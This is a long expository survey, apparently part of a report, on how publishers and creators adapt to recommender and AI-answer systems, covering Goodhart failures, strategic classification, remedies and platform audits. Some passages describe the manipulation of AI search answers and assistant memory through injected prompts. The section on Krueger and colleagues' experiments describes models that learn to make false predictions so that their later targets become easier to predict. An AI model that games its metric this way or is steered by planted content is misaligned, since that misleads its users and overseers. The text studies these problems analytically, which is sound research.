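With five publishers and m at its maximum of 0.2, a text 0.1 from the answer gets 24% of the citations if the others are on average 0.3 away. If the answer also draws on every publisher's text, the publishers are certain to stop changing their texts eventually, provided they ignore very small gains. The proof uses a quantity that rises by exactly as much as a publisher gains from any change. This quantity has an upper limit, so publishers must eventually run out of changes that bring more than a very small gain.

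The formula for this quantity includes the distances from each text to the platform's own knowledge, to the other texts, and to the publisher's original text, but it doesn't include the user's question. The platform's own knowledge may reflect the question, but if α is 1, that knowledge drops out of the formula and publishers adapt only to one another. They can then reach a stable state without any pressure to write what the user asked for.

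The guarantee fails when the answer uses only the texts closest to the question, which is how most web-based tools work. A tiny edit can bring one text into the answer and push another out, so a publisher's payoff can jump. Dekel and colleagues also tried a rule that spreads citations more smoothly, as the recommender in the exposure games spreads displays. This rule has no general guarantee of stability, but every simulation in which the answer used all the texts reached a stable outcome.

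Those simulations had five publishers and 500 runs for each setting. Citing only the closest text almost never led to a stable state, but it generally gave users more relevant answers and citations than the two gentler rules did. However, when the answer depended entirely on publishers' texts, the gentler rules gave more relevant answers. Publishers also did better under the gentler rules because they had to change their texts less. A platform that wants a stable set of sources may therefore have to accept less relevant answers.

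"Relevant" here means close to the question, whether or not the content is true, so a post about the Cactus Gravity Protocol would be highly relevant to a question about it. The simulated publishers also know exactly how each edit will affect the answer, while real publishers can't be sure that the same question will get the same answer twice. The paper studies how publishers learn, and the platform's model is never retrained.

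### How companies respond

Google announced on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. According to eWeek, it describes this as a clarification of rules it already enforced. A Google spokesman told Mims, for the same Wall Street Journal column, that the company's AI search features rely on ranking systems it has defended against SEO tricks for years, and that it filters and checks the data used by its Gemini models. Of the measures described here, only this filtering might address manipulation through training data. OpenAI told Mims that it tries to detect and disrupt sources that have low credibility or appear to be part of covert influence campaigns.

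Microsoft says it protects its assistant's memory by blocking known types of malicious prompt, separating users' instructions from outside content, and letting users inspect and delete what the assistant has stored. Separating the two is difficult when a company's link fills in the user's message box, because the company's instruction then looks like something the user typed.

None of these companies gives a figure for how well its measures work. Liu and colleagues informed all ten platforms of their findings, but they tested before Google's May announcement, so their results don't show whether it made a difference. Repeating the tests with new invented topics would be a straightforward way to find out.

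They also suggest that platforms limit how much any one site contributes to an answer, give less weight to very recent posts from ordinary users, and look for groups of similar posts published together. They haven't tested these defences, and they acknowledge that limiting each site's contribution could harm answers on specialised subjects that only a few sites cover. Giving less weight to new posts would cause a similar problem. If the bicycle shop owner is the first to notice that a new tyre punctures easily, his warning will resemble a planted claim, because it will be a recent post from a little-known source about something nobody else has covered.

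## Choosing an objective when producers respond to it

Suppose every repair video on a platform is two minutes long. Ranking the videos by minutes watched then gives the same order as ranking them by the share of each video watched. The two objectives are therefore indistinguishable in the log, but producers will respond to them differently. The bicycle shop owner could keep his video as it is, cut it to 30 seconds, or pad it to ten minutes.

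| Version | Minutes watched | Share watched |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.45 | 90% |
| 2 minutes | 1.2 | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 30% |

The first objective rewards creators for padding their videos, and the second rewards them for shortening them. Under either objective, the platform will soon have few two-minute videos, even if two minutes is the best length for explaining how to fix a puncture.

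A test on past data shows how well an objective ranks the items that producers made under earlier objectives, but not what they will make next. Better predictions of what viewers will watch don't solve this, because both objectives could use perfect predictions.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four kinds, which often occur together.

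Regressional failure happens even if producers do nothing, because choosing the items with the highest scores also selects for luck. If a video's score is its value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, videos that score 10 points above average are, on average, worth only 5 points more than the average video. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of failure to correct, because a statistician can shrink the estimates toward the average.

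Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes items beyond the range in which the proxy worked. Ten comments on a repair video may mean viewers found it useful, while a thousand probably mean they are arguing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest scores can mislead even when the score is just value plus error. With normally distributed errors, the damage is mild. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values, a higher score among the top scorers tends to mean a lower value. This matters for feeds because they show only the top scorers. Views on TikTok are spread very unevenly across videos, but we can't tell from this whether the value of the videos or the error in measuring it is more uneven.

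In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score AI-written answers, gives the example of length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure happens when someone whose goals differ from the designer's causes the collapse. The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful. The criticism is fair for feeds, where the category covers a shop owner who rewords a caption, an Instagram engagement group and a network of 25,000 accounts. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) divides multiparty failures more finely, for example by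 separating false inputs from coordination failures.

Producers can also help a platform even when their goals differ from its own. A shop owner who wants customers, for example, may respond to the ranking by making a better repair video. A designer therefore needs to know when producers will choose to do better work.

### Making honest work pay

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the measures that these activities raise:

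measure = f(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the effort spent on one activity, each α is how much that activity adds per unit of effort, and f allows for diminishing returns.

The main example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating is the faster way to raise either score alone. But to match an hour of study on both, a student needs 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in all.

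The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by weighting the two scores appropriately. If each counts for half the grade and there are no diminishing returns, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on the test adds 2.4 points, so the student cheats. If cheating raises a score by 5 points an hour, no weights will make the student study, because 48 minutes of cheating can produce the same scores as an hour of study.

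Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. If a scoring rule never lowers the score when a measure rises, a weighted sum of the measures can induce any mix of effort that the rule can. Feeds already use weighted sums, so their engineers may need measures that all rise with good work more than they need a more complicated formula.

A restaurant on a review site, for instance, can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings both good reviews and visitors. A site that balances reviews and check-ins in its ranking gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

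To choose good weights, the evaluator has to know how much each activity adds to each measure. On a real platform these amounts change as people invent new tricks, so good weights may not stay good. For example, a trick that added 2.1 points an hour to both the test and the homework would beat study under any weighting.

### Why gaming is hard to tell from improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as a response to the rule that raises the true outcome. Gaming changes the prediction without changing the outcome. For a whole population, they measure

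improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

One example is a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Being skilled may lead programmers to contribute more, or contributing may make them more skilled. Records of past applicants could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions would raise skill only in the second.

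It might seem that a platform should simply ignore any feature that doesn't cause value. Miller and colleagues show that this isn't quite right. Suppose a feed rewards comments that thank the creator, which are a result of a useful video and not a cause of its usefulness. The shop owner can raise the video's usefulness by a and the number of thanks by b, at a cost of

½a² + kab + ½(1 + k²)b².

If each unit of thanks is worth 1 to him, his best choice is b = 1 and a = −k. When k is −0.5, working on the video makes thanks easier to get, so usefulness rises by 0.5. When k is zero, he only begs for thanks. When k is 0.5, begging takes effort away from the video, and usefulness falls by 0.5. The same objective can therefore lead to better videos, pure gaming or worse videos, depending on which activities producers find easy to combine.

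Their main result is that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that leads to improvement, or establish that none exists. A researcher who knew that two variables were linked, but not which one affected the other, could use it to look for a rule that raises the second when people can directly change only the first. If the procedure found one, the first variable must affect the second. If it found none, the second must affect the first, assuming that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Repeating this for every link would reveal the direction of every effect, which generally can't be learned from past records alone.

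Experiments can supply the missing knowledge, so Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the task is impossible. To find out whether tool lists help viewers, a platform could ask a random half of its repair channels to begin each video with one, then survey the viewers of both groups. The experiment wouldn't show what happens once lists improve a video's rank, because creators who add one only for the ranking may do it carelessly.

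A feed is also a harder case than hiring, because an employer can eventually see whether a programmer is any good, but a platform rarely records whether a viewer was glad to have watched something. Viewers also disagree. One person may see a party's attack on a rival as abuse and another may see it as a necessary warning. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" is often a moral judgement, usually made from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people may have a legitimate claim to some control over a rule that affects them, whether or not their response counts as gaming.

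Some adaptation harms the people who adapt. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare risk tool that counted a family's use of public services. She worried that families might forgo food stamps or public housing to avoid seeming high-risk.

### Accuracy can reward the wrong changes

A platform that tries to avoid these judgements by aiming only for accurate predictions can still cause harm, because a model can become more accurate by making people more predictable. In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the performatively optimal model made bolder predictions partly because those predictions made the outcome less random.

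Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training methods lead a model to change people in ways that make them easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the model to act on it. Ordinary retraining tends to keep this incentive hidden because it fits each model to existing records and gives it no credit for making later records easier to predict.

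In their first test, a model predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the error on the other number in the next, so it reduces total error if the other number's variance is much above 0.25. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never made such predictions.

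The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the false prediction, although the measure of performance hadn't changed. This happened because the replacement step favoured models that had made their own later predictions easier.

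In the second test, a model played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the model to value only the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again often led it to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, also led it to cooperate in three of five runs, without any population. A model that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the reward for the earlier move was credited to the current one.

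Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra effect appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. Because the simulation assumes that recommendations change people, it shows only how much the training method adds to that change.

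One proposed remedy was to keep moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The experiments had no producers, but they selected among models by results, as engineers do when they run several versions in live trials and keep the best. They suggest that a version that makes its users more predictable could win a long trial, because each version usually has its own group of users. All the versions share the same producers, however, so if one version changes what creators make, the other versions benefit too. Live trials may therefore reveal the incentive to change users but not the incentive to change producers.

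A system can also do good by making its predictions wrong. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that prompts the driver to brake. The warning works if the predicted crash doesn't happen, but it would count as a failure if the system were judged only on accuracy.

### Remedies and how producers could adapt to them

A platform can change what its model learns, how it divides exposure, what it pays for, or how much producers know. Each change gives producers something new to adapt to.

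| Remedy | What it changes | How producers could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating responses | Training includes a forecast of what producers will make next | Respond in ways the forecast leaves out |
| Rewarding diversity | Producers gain by moving in different directions | Change an item's category but not its content |
| Fair exposure | Neglected items get more places | Split one large account into many small ones |
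| Survey labels | The model learns what viewers say they valued | Ask loyal followers for good ratings |
| Approval across opposed groups | A post needs support from both sides | Run accounts that pose as opponents |
| Different payments | Income depends less on reach | Fake whatever the platform pays for |
| Secrecy | Producers don't know what pays | Experiment, or buy advice |
| Randomness | Each trick gains less on average | Look for cheaper tricks |

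### Training on predicted responses

Many platforms make feeds more varied by reordering the list at the end, for instance by removing items that resemble those above them. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, object that this changes what people see but not what producers make. They train the ranking model to maximise

accuracy on current items + λ × diversity of the items after producers respond,

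where λ sets how much diversity counts. To forecast the response, they assume that each producer moves towards the average taste of its potential audience. The new item points in the direction of

audience taste + 2α × old item,

where α is the cost of change. Suppose a quiet restaurant, (0, 1), has potential customers who on average want live music, (1, 0). If change is cheap, with α = 0.1, the restaurant becomes (0.98, 0.20) and is nearly all live music. With α = 2 it becomes (0.24, 0.97) and stays mostly quiet.

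The platform steers producers through its estimates of users' tastes. To make two restaurants more different, it has to rank with estimates that give them reasons to change in different ways, and these may not be its best guesses about what customers like. The method also needs some initial variety, because two restaurants with exactly the same potential customers become identical whatever the platform does if changing costs them nothing.

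Eilat and Rosenfeld tested the method on Yelp data covering 236 users and 1,520 restaurants, with ten rounds of retraining. When restaurants could change easily, training for accuracy alone reduced diversity by about 40%, and reordering the lists hardly helped. Rewarding diversity among the current restaurants preserved about 80% of the original diversity but reduced ranking accuracy by about 13%. Anticipating the restaurants' responses doubled the original diversity for the same loss of accuracy, and kept diversity at least at its starting level with almost no loss.

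Two of their other results make the method less appealing. When they stopped rewarding diversity after five rounds, it fell immediately, so a platform would have to keep rewarding it. When change was expensive, the method based only on current restaurants eventually did just as well, and anticipating changes only brought the gains sooner.

Training for accuracy alone sometimes produced almost perfect rankings while diversity collapsed. Eilat and Rosenfeld suggest the restaurants had become so similar that almost any ten would make a good list. Accuracy rose because producers had made ranking easier, much as it did when the news recommender changed its users.

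The formula determined how restaurants responded, and a model trained on real reviews generated customers' opinions of the altered restaurants. The experiment therefore shows that anticipating responses can work if the forecast is right, but it doesn't show that real owners behave this way. Eilat and Rosenfeld also left future accuracy out of the objective because predicting how much people will like altered items is a difficult causal problem, the same obstacle Miller and colleagues identified.

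*Performative Debias with Fair-exposure Optimization Driven by Strategic Agents in Recommender Systems* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to help less popular items. It reports good results on public and company data, again with simulated creators. It measures fairness by applying the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to the relevance of the items in a list. The method aims for a relatively high coefficient, so that lists include items of low as well as high relevance. A list with relevance scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a coefficient of zero, and replacing one item with another that scores 0.1 raises it to 0.28. The coefficient is the same whether the new item is a neglected one that deserves a chance or just a poor match.

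### Changing the labels or the payments

A platform can also ask a sample of viewers whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict their answers. In the earlier example of provocative headlines, copying weakened the reward when the model was retrained on quality labels, but not when it was retrained on clicks. Survey answers are closer to quality labels, so retraining on them should also weaken the reward for copying, though people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best.

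Survey answers are also scarce. To distinguish a video that 60% of viewers value from one that 50% value, at two standard errors, a platform needs about 200 answers for each. If one viewer in 500 answers, that takes 100,000 views per video. For small channels, the platform would have to rely on the model's predictions from video features, and other producers can copy those features. Facebook's surveys in 2018 did at least show that many users thought their feeds had got worse. But Facebook was using the surveys to check its ranking, so they don't show how producers respond when survey answers determine the ranking.

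When people disagree about what is valuable, a platform can rank posts by approval across opposed groups. Suppose 60% of a party's supporters and 5% of its opponents approve of its attack on a rival, while 30% of supporters and 25% of opponents approve of its post about a bus route. If the groups are the same size, the attack has the higher average approval, 32.5% compared with 27.5%. If the platform instead ranks each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, the bus post ranks higher, with 25% compared with 5%, and making the attack more popular with supporters would not raise its rank.

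Biswas and Lin's study of state legislators offers some indirect support, since legislators mentioned the other party slightly more often after posts that did so had done well. But the rule penalises an accurate report of corruption if one side doesn't want to hear it, and it encourages parties to write posts that nobody could dislike. The platform also has to decide which division between people matters.

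A platform can change how it pays creators without changing how it ranks their work. Suppose one video gets 10,000 views and 30% of viewers are glad they watched, while another gets 6,000 views and 60% are glad. Paying per view favours the first video, but paying per satisfied viewer favours the second, which has 3,600 satisfied viewers to the first's 3,000. The platform can also wait to pay until it has slower evidence, such as whether viewers come back the next month, whereas it has to rank a post within minutes. Changing payments doesn't influence a political party that wants votes or a shop that wants customers, because neither relies on the platform's payments for income.

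### Secrecy and randomness

Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider secrecy a robust solution. People can work out much of a rule by watching its decisions, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage. A rule that nobody could influence would prevent gaming but also remove any reason to improve.

Secrecy can make predictions worse. Podimata describes work by Ghalme and colleagues on the "price of opacity", the extra prediction error when people respond to a hidden rule instead of a published one. This difference can be positive or negative. The designer can predict how people will respond to a rule they know, but has to guess how they will respond if they are guessing the rule. Podimata also describes a compromise by Cohen and colleagues, in which the designer releases information gradually, so qualified people learn enough to pass but unqualified people don't learn enough to cheat.

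Randomness can discourage gaming even when everyone knows the rule. In the earlier admissions example, a fixed requirement of 149 books selected the right families, those with at least 100, but made many of them buy more. The school could instead hold a lottery in which the chance of a place rises evenly from zero at 74 books to certainty at 125. If a place is worth 2 to a family, each extra book adds about 0.039 to the family's expected benefit, just less than its cost of 0.04, so nobody buys any. However, the lottery makes some wrong decisions, since a family with 80 books may get in while one with 120 doesn't.

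Podimata reports that Braverman and Garg prove a designer may need a random rule to get the most accurate decisions, although using one could be legally difficult. Feeds can use chance more freely than schools, because a post that isn't shown this evening can be shown tomorrow. But randomness spreads exposure more evenly, and in Hron and colleagues' model, more even exposure led creators to make more similar items.

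### Who decides what gets made

Some of these remedies deliberately influence what people create. One objection is that a platform shouldn't decide whether a restaurant has live music or which subjects a political party writes about. Its idea of diversity or quality may be wrong, and it may prefer whatever suits its advertisers.

Every ranking influences supply. A platform that chooses between ranking videos by minutes watched and by the share of each video watched is also choosing between long and short videos, even if no one discusses length. Even chronological order influences supply, because it rewards people who post often.

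This is a good answer to anyone who wants a ranking with no influence, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. A platform that accidentally encourages long videos has no particular reason to defend them and can change the formula when someone complains, whereas one that trains a model to move producers in a chosen direction will keep correcting for their resistance. The second platform may also give users slightly worse matches today to get the supply it wants later, as Eilat and Rosenfeld's method does. Anticipating people's responses doesn't necessarily benefit them either, and in the hiring model of Somerstep and colleagues it could leave workers worse off.

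Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a model's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. They usually favour the first, because people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. A platform could likewise avoid rewarding a model for making creators more predictable, while still letting creators change their subjects and styles for their own reasons. If it wanted to encourage something specific, such as more variety among restaurants, it could publish that aim and how much weight it carries. An owner whose quiet restaurant kept being ranked below one with live music would then at least know whether the platform had intended that.

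## Auditing a system whose inputs adapt to it

An audit of a ranking system is an independent check of what the system does, by a regulator, a hired firm or academic researchers. If producers adapt, an audit has to establish how a ranking rule affects what people see once producers have responded to it. Let V(rule, posts) be the average value viewers get when a rule ranks a given set of posts. The full effect of replacing an old rule with a new one is then

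effect = V(new rule, posts made under the new rule) − V(old rule, posts made under the old rule).

Most tests change the rule but leave the posts as they are.

### What a test on 5% of users misses

Suppose a video platform tests a new ranking rule on a random 5% of viewers before launching it to everyone. Adapting to the rule costs each creator $2 and earns them $10 if the rule applies to every viewer. During the test, adapting would earn only $0.50, less than it costs, so creators wait until the full launch to adapt. The test therefore doesn't measure how the rule performs on the videos creators make after launch.

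The error can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose viewers rate their feeds as follows.

| | Original videos | Adapted videos |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| New rule | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The test compares 6.6 with 6.0 and shows a gain of 0.6. The launch takes viewers from 6.0 to 5.5, a loss of 0.5.

A bigger test doesn't solve this. Once the test covers more than 20% of viewers, creators gain more than they lose by adapting, so they adapt. But they upload the same video for everyone, so viewers in the control group see adapted videos too. The test now compares ratings of 5.5 and 5.2 and shows a gain of 0.3. The platform might notice that ratings had fallen in both groups, but it could easily blame the season or the news.

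If creators instead responded by making better videos, the 5% test would underestimate the rule's benefits.

### What each method can see

If auditors have a system's code, weights and trained model, they can see how it computes its scores, but not how creators respond to it.

Researchers who can't see a platform's code often use sockpuppets, which are automated test accounts that behave in a fixed way. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran such accounts in pairs. One account watched, liked or followed according to a plan, and the other served as a control. This allows a well-controlled comparison, but the accounts don't behave much like people. Real users can also request their own records under European privacy law and donate them to researchers. These records show natural behaviour, but researchers can't vary one thing at a time. Data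 from a platform's API, an interface through which outside software can collect posts, show what people publish but not how the system ranked it.

In user-side experiments, researchers change what volunteers see. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to do this without the platform's cooperation, using a browser extension that captures the feed, applies the experimental changes and displays the result. But if 1,000 out of 100 million viewers see the new ranking, the creator in the example gains 0.0001 by adapting to it, so the creator has no reason to respond.

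| Method | Deployed rule | Producers' response | Logged data | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Yes, if complete | No | No | The procedure only |
| Test accounts | Inferred from their feeds | No | Their own records | No |
| Donated data | Inferred from real feeds | Only if it covers a rule change | The donors' share | No |
| API data | No | Yes, if collected over time | Public counts | No |
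| User-side experiments | Replaced by the researchers | No | Volunteers' responses | No |
| Producer-side experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with separate models |
| Whole-market experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with separate models |

The last two usually need the platform's cooperation, which is one reason outsiders know much more about feeds than about how feeds affect supply.

### An audit of Twitter's engagement ranking

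*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user. At the same moment, the researchers used Twitter's API to find the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

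The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
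| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. The study is strong evidence that the algorithm selected angrier tweets than users would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. However, the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and answering questions about twenty tweets is not much like ordinary scrolling.

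The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The audit holds the supply of posts fixed. Both feeds drew on tweets that people wrote while Twitter ranked by engagement, so the chronological feed doesn't show what Twitter would have looked like without that ranking. Suppose engagement ranking had raised the share of tweets that are angry from 10% to 15%, and the algorithm then filled 25% of the feed with them. The audit would compare that 25% with 15% in the chronological feed and find a difference of 10 percentage points, but the full effect would be 15. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and think the long-term effects may be larger than those they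 measured. They add that the algorithm influences whom people follow, which also changes the chronological feed.

Longer experiments can have the same gap. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months. The 2023 study also couldn't measure any effect that ranking has on users by changing what other people post.

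### Varying the rule for producers or whole markets

A platform has to give producers a reason to respond before it can observe their response. It could apply the new rule, for every viewer, to videos from a random 5% of creators. These creators would then gain close to the full 10 by adapting, so they would adapt, and the platform could compare their videos with everyone else's. More exposure may be enough incentive even without money. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites Srinivasan's work on Reddit, where anonymous creators responded strongly to attention although they had little chance to earn income or a reputation.

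Such a trial shows how creators change their videos, but most viewers would still see mainly unchanged videos. One solution is to set aside two small groups of viewers. The first sees only videos from the 5%, ranked by the new rule, and the second sees only videos from an equally large random set of other creators, ranked by the old one. In the example, this comparison would correctly give 5.5 for the first group and 6.0 for the second.

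A randomized trial can still go wrong, because creators in the two groups compete for the same viewers. If 50 creators out of 1,000 adapt and each gains 40% more views, those views come from the other 950. When all 1,000 adapt, they can't all gain 40%, so some may give up and others may try something more extreme. A trick that viewers enjoy from 50 creators may also annoy them when 1,000 use it. Creators outside the trial may copy those who seem to be doing well, which shrinks the measured difference. As Hron and colleagues noted, creators can also reasonably object if they lose part of their audience because of a random draw.

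A platform can avoid most of this by changing the rule for a whole market, such as a country or a language, and keeping the old rule in others. Everyone in the market then adapts and competes under the same rule. But this works only if the market contains most of its creators' audience. An Irish creator with a tenth of her viewers in Ireland gains only 1 by adapting to a rule used only there, so she doesn't adapt. A Hungarian creator does adapt if 90% of his viewers are in Hungary, because he gains 9.

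The main difficulty is the small number of markets. Suppose viewers' ratings also drift for unrelated reasons, by amounts that vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five markets under each rule, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32, so a true fall of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from chance. Twenty markets under each rule would reduce the standard error to 0.16, but few platforms have forty markets with separate audiences. Having millions of viewers in each market doesn't reduce this error, because the drift affects all viewers in a market together. A market test also exposes a whole country to a rule that may be harmful, perhaps during an election.

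Alternating the two rules, for instance weekly, gives more comparisons. But when a rule applies half of the time, a creator gains 5 by adapting to it, which is still more than the cost. Creators therefore adapt and stay adapted, and the platform again compares 5.5 with 5.2. To avoid this, each period would have to be long enough for creators to change their habits, and then change them back.

In all these designs, a shared prediction model can carry the effects of the new rule into the control group. If the platform trains one model on the records from Hungary and Portugal together, Hungarian creators' adaptation also affects the rankings in Portugal. To observe the whole loop, the platform would have to train a separate model for each group, and a small group's model would have much less data. For advertisers, Bottou and colleagues proposed calculating the response instead of observing it.

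### Performative power

Whether a short test misleads depends on how much producers would change. Hardt and colleagues call a platform's ability to cause such change its performative power. Their definition starts from a group of participants, a description of each participant's data, and a list of changes that the platform could make to its algorithm:

Each change on the list has an average distance between participants' current data and the data they would have if the platform made that change. P is the largest of these averages.

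An investigator could measure a platform's power over creators by how much changes to its ranking would alter the length of their videos. Suppose that ranking by minutes watched would lead 300 of 1,000 creators to add six minutes to their videos, an average change of 1.8 minutes across all 1,000. Ranking by the share of each video watched would lead 500 creators to cut two minutes, an average change of 1.0 minute. Performative power is the largest average change that any of the ranking changes under consideration would cause, so it is 1.8 minutes if these are the only two and at least 1.8 if there are others. An investigator can therefore get a lower bound by testing a single ranking change, without knowing the platform's objective or defining its market.

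The choice of distance determines what the number measures. The distance could represent how hard it is for creators to change their videos, or the harm to viewers. A plain measure such as minutes counts any change, so it doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement.

If a platform had little power over creators, their posts would stay much the same under any ranking rule, so an ordinary test on users would be a good guide to a rule's effects. In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, people spend no more on adapting to a platform than they gain by using it instead of their best alternative. A creator who would earn 10 on the platform and 6 elsewhere will spend at most 4. If two platforms are perfect substitutes, each has zero power at equilibrium. This is a limiting case because real platforms have different audiences.

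*An engine not a camera*, by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, provides the best field measurement of how people who search respond to ranking. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged results on Google and Bing, and more than 80 participants made about 57,000 searches with it over five months. When the extension swapped the first two results on Google, the result that had been first lost 42% of its clicks. When it was moved to third place, it lost more than 50%. When it was moved down one place on pages that also showed ads or shopping boxes, it lost 66% in total.

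The researchers relate this to the European Commission's case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* gives their rough calculation for a rival service. Suppose Google supplies 80% of the visits to the rival's site, and 70% of those come when the site is among the top two results. Taking the average effect in those two places as 80% of the 66% loss, Google can influence

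0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic.

These results measure power over searchers. They suggest that publishers have a strong reason to adapt, since dropping one place can reduce a site's clicks by 42%, but they don't show how much publishers change their pages. The method also relies on one search not affecting another, which is reasonable for people who never see each other's results but not for creators, who compete. Nobody seems to have published a comparable field measurement for creators.

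### Disclosure and gaming

Publishing a platform's ranking rule would make the system easier for outsiders to check, but also easier for producers to game. A leak of Google documents illustrates both effects. In May 2024 the search marketers Rand Fishkin and Mike King drew attention to more than 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had appeared in a public code repository. The pages described over 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store, including click records and a site-wide authority score. Google's representatives had earlier denied or played down using such signals in ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that was outdated, incomplete or out of context.

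The warning was partly fair. The documents contained no weights and didn't show which attributes the live ranking used. Outsiders could use them to challenge Google's public statements, but not to work out why one page ranked above another. The documents also gave search consultants a long list of things to try.

Partial disclosure may help producers more than auditors. X, for example, published its code without the weights. An auditor needs the weights, the trained model and the data to find out what the system does, but a creator who wants more reach can use much less information, such as the fact that replies count in a post's favour.

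Secrecy discourages adaptation because publishers don't know which changes will improve their ranking. Suppose a publisher knows of ten features that might matter, but only one does. Changing any feature costs $1, and changing the right one earns $4. A change picked at random earns $0.40 on average, which is less than it costs, so the publisher leaves the page alone. Once Google reveals the right feature, every publisher changes it. If the feature is how often a phrase appears, readers gain nothing and the feature stops being informative. But if it is how fast the page loads, readers get the faster pages that secrecy had prevented.

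The argument for secrecy is strongest for ranking features that are easy to fake. But secrecy favours producers who can pay for experiments and advice. Supporters of disclosure can add that creators who know the ranking rule waste less effort acting on false beliefs about it. Opponents can reply that having to publish every change would slow a platform's response to spam.

One compromise is to publish the objective and show the weights, models and test results only to auditors who keep them confidential. The public then has to trust the auditors and may learn little, as happened in the first major case under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission didn't publish its decision against X, and the text became available only when the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. According to Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid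 to Call It a Win*, the Commission had argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate.

### Audits that the platform can recognise, and results that expire

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A platform could do the same if it recognised an auditor's accounts. It could also treat them differently without meaning to mislead anyone. Platforms look for automated accounts because engagement farms use them, and a filter that discounts fake likes will discount an auditor's likes too.

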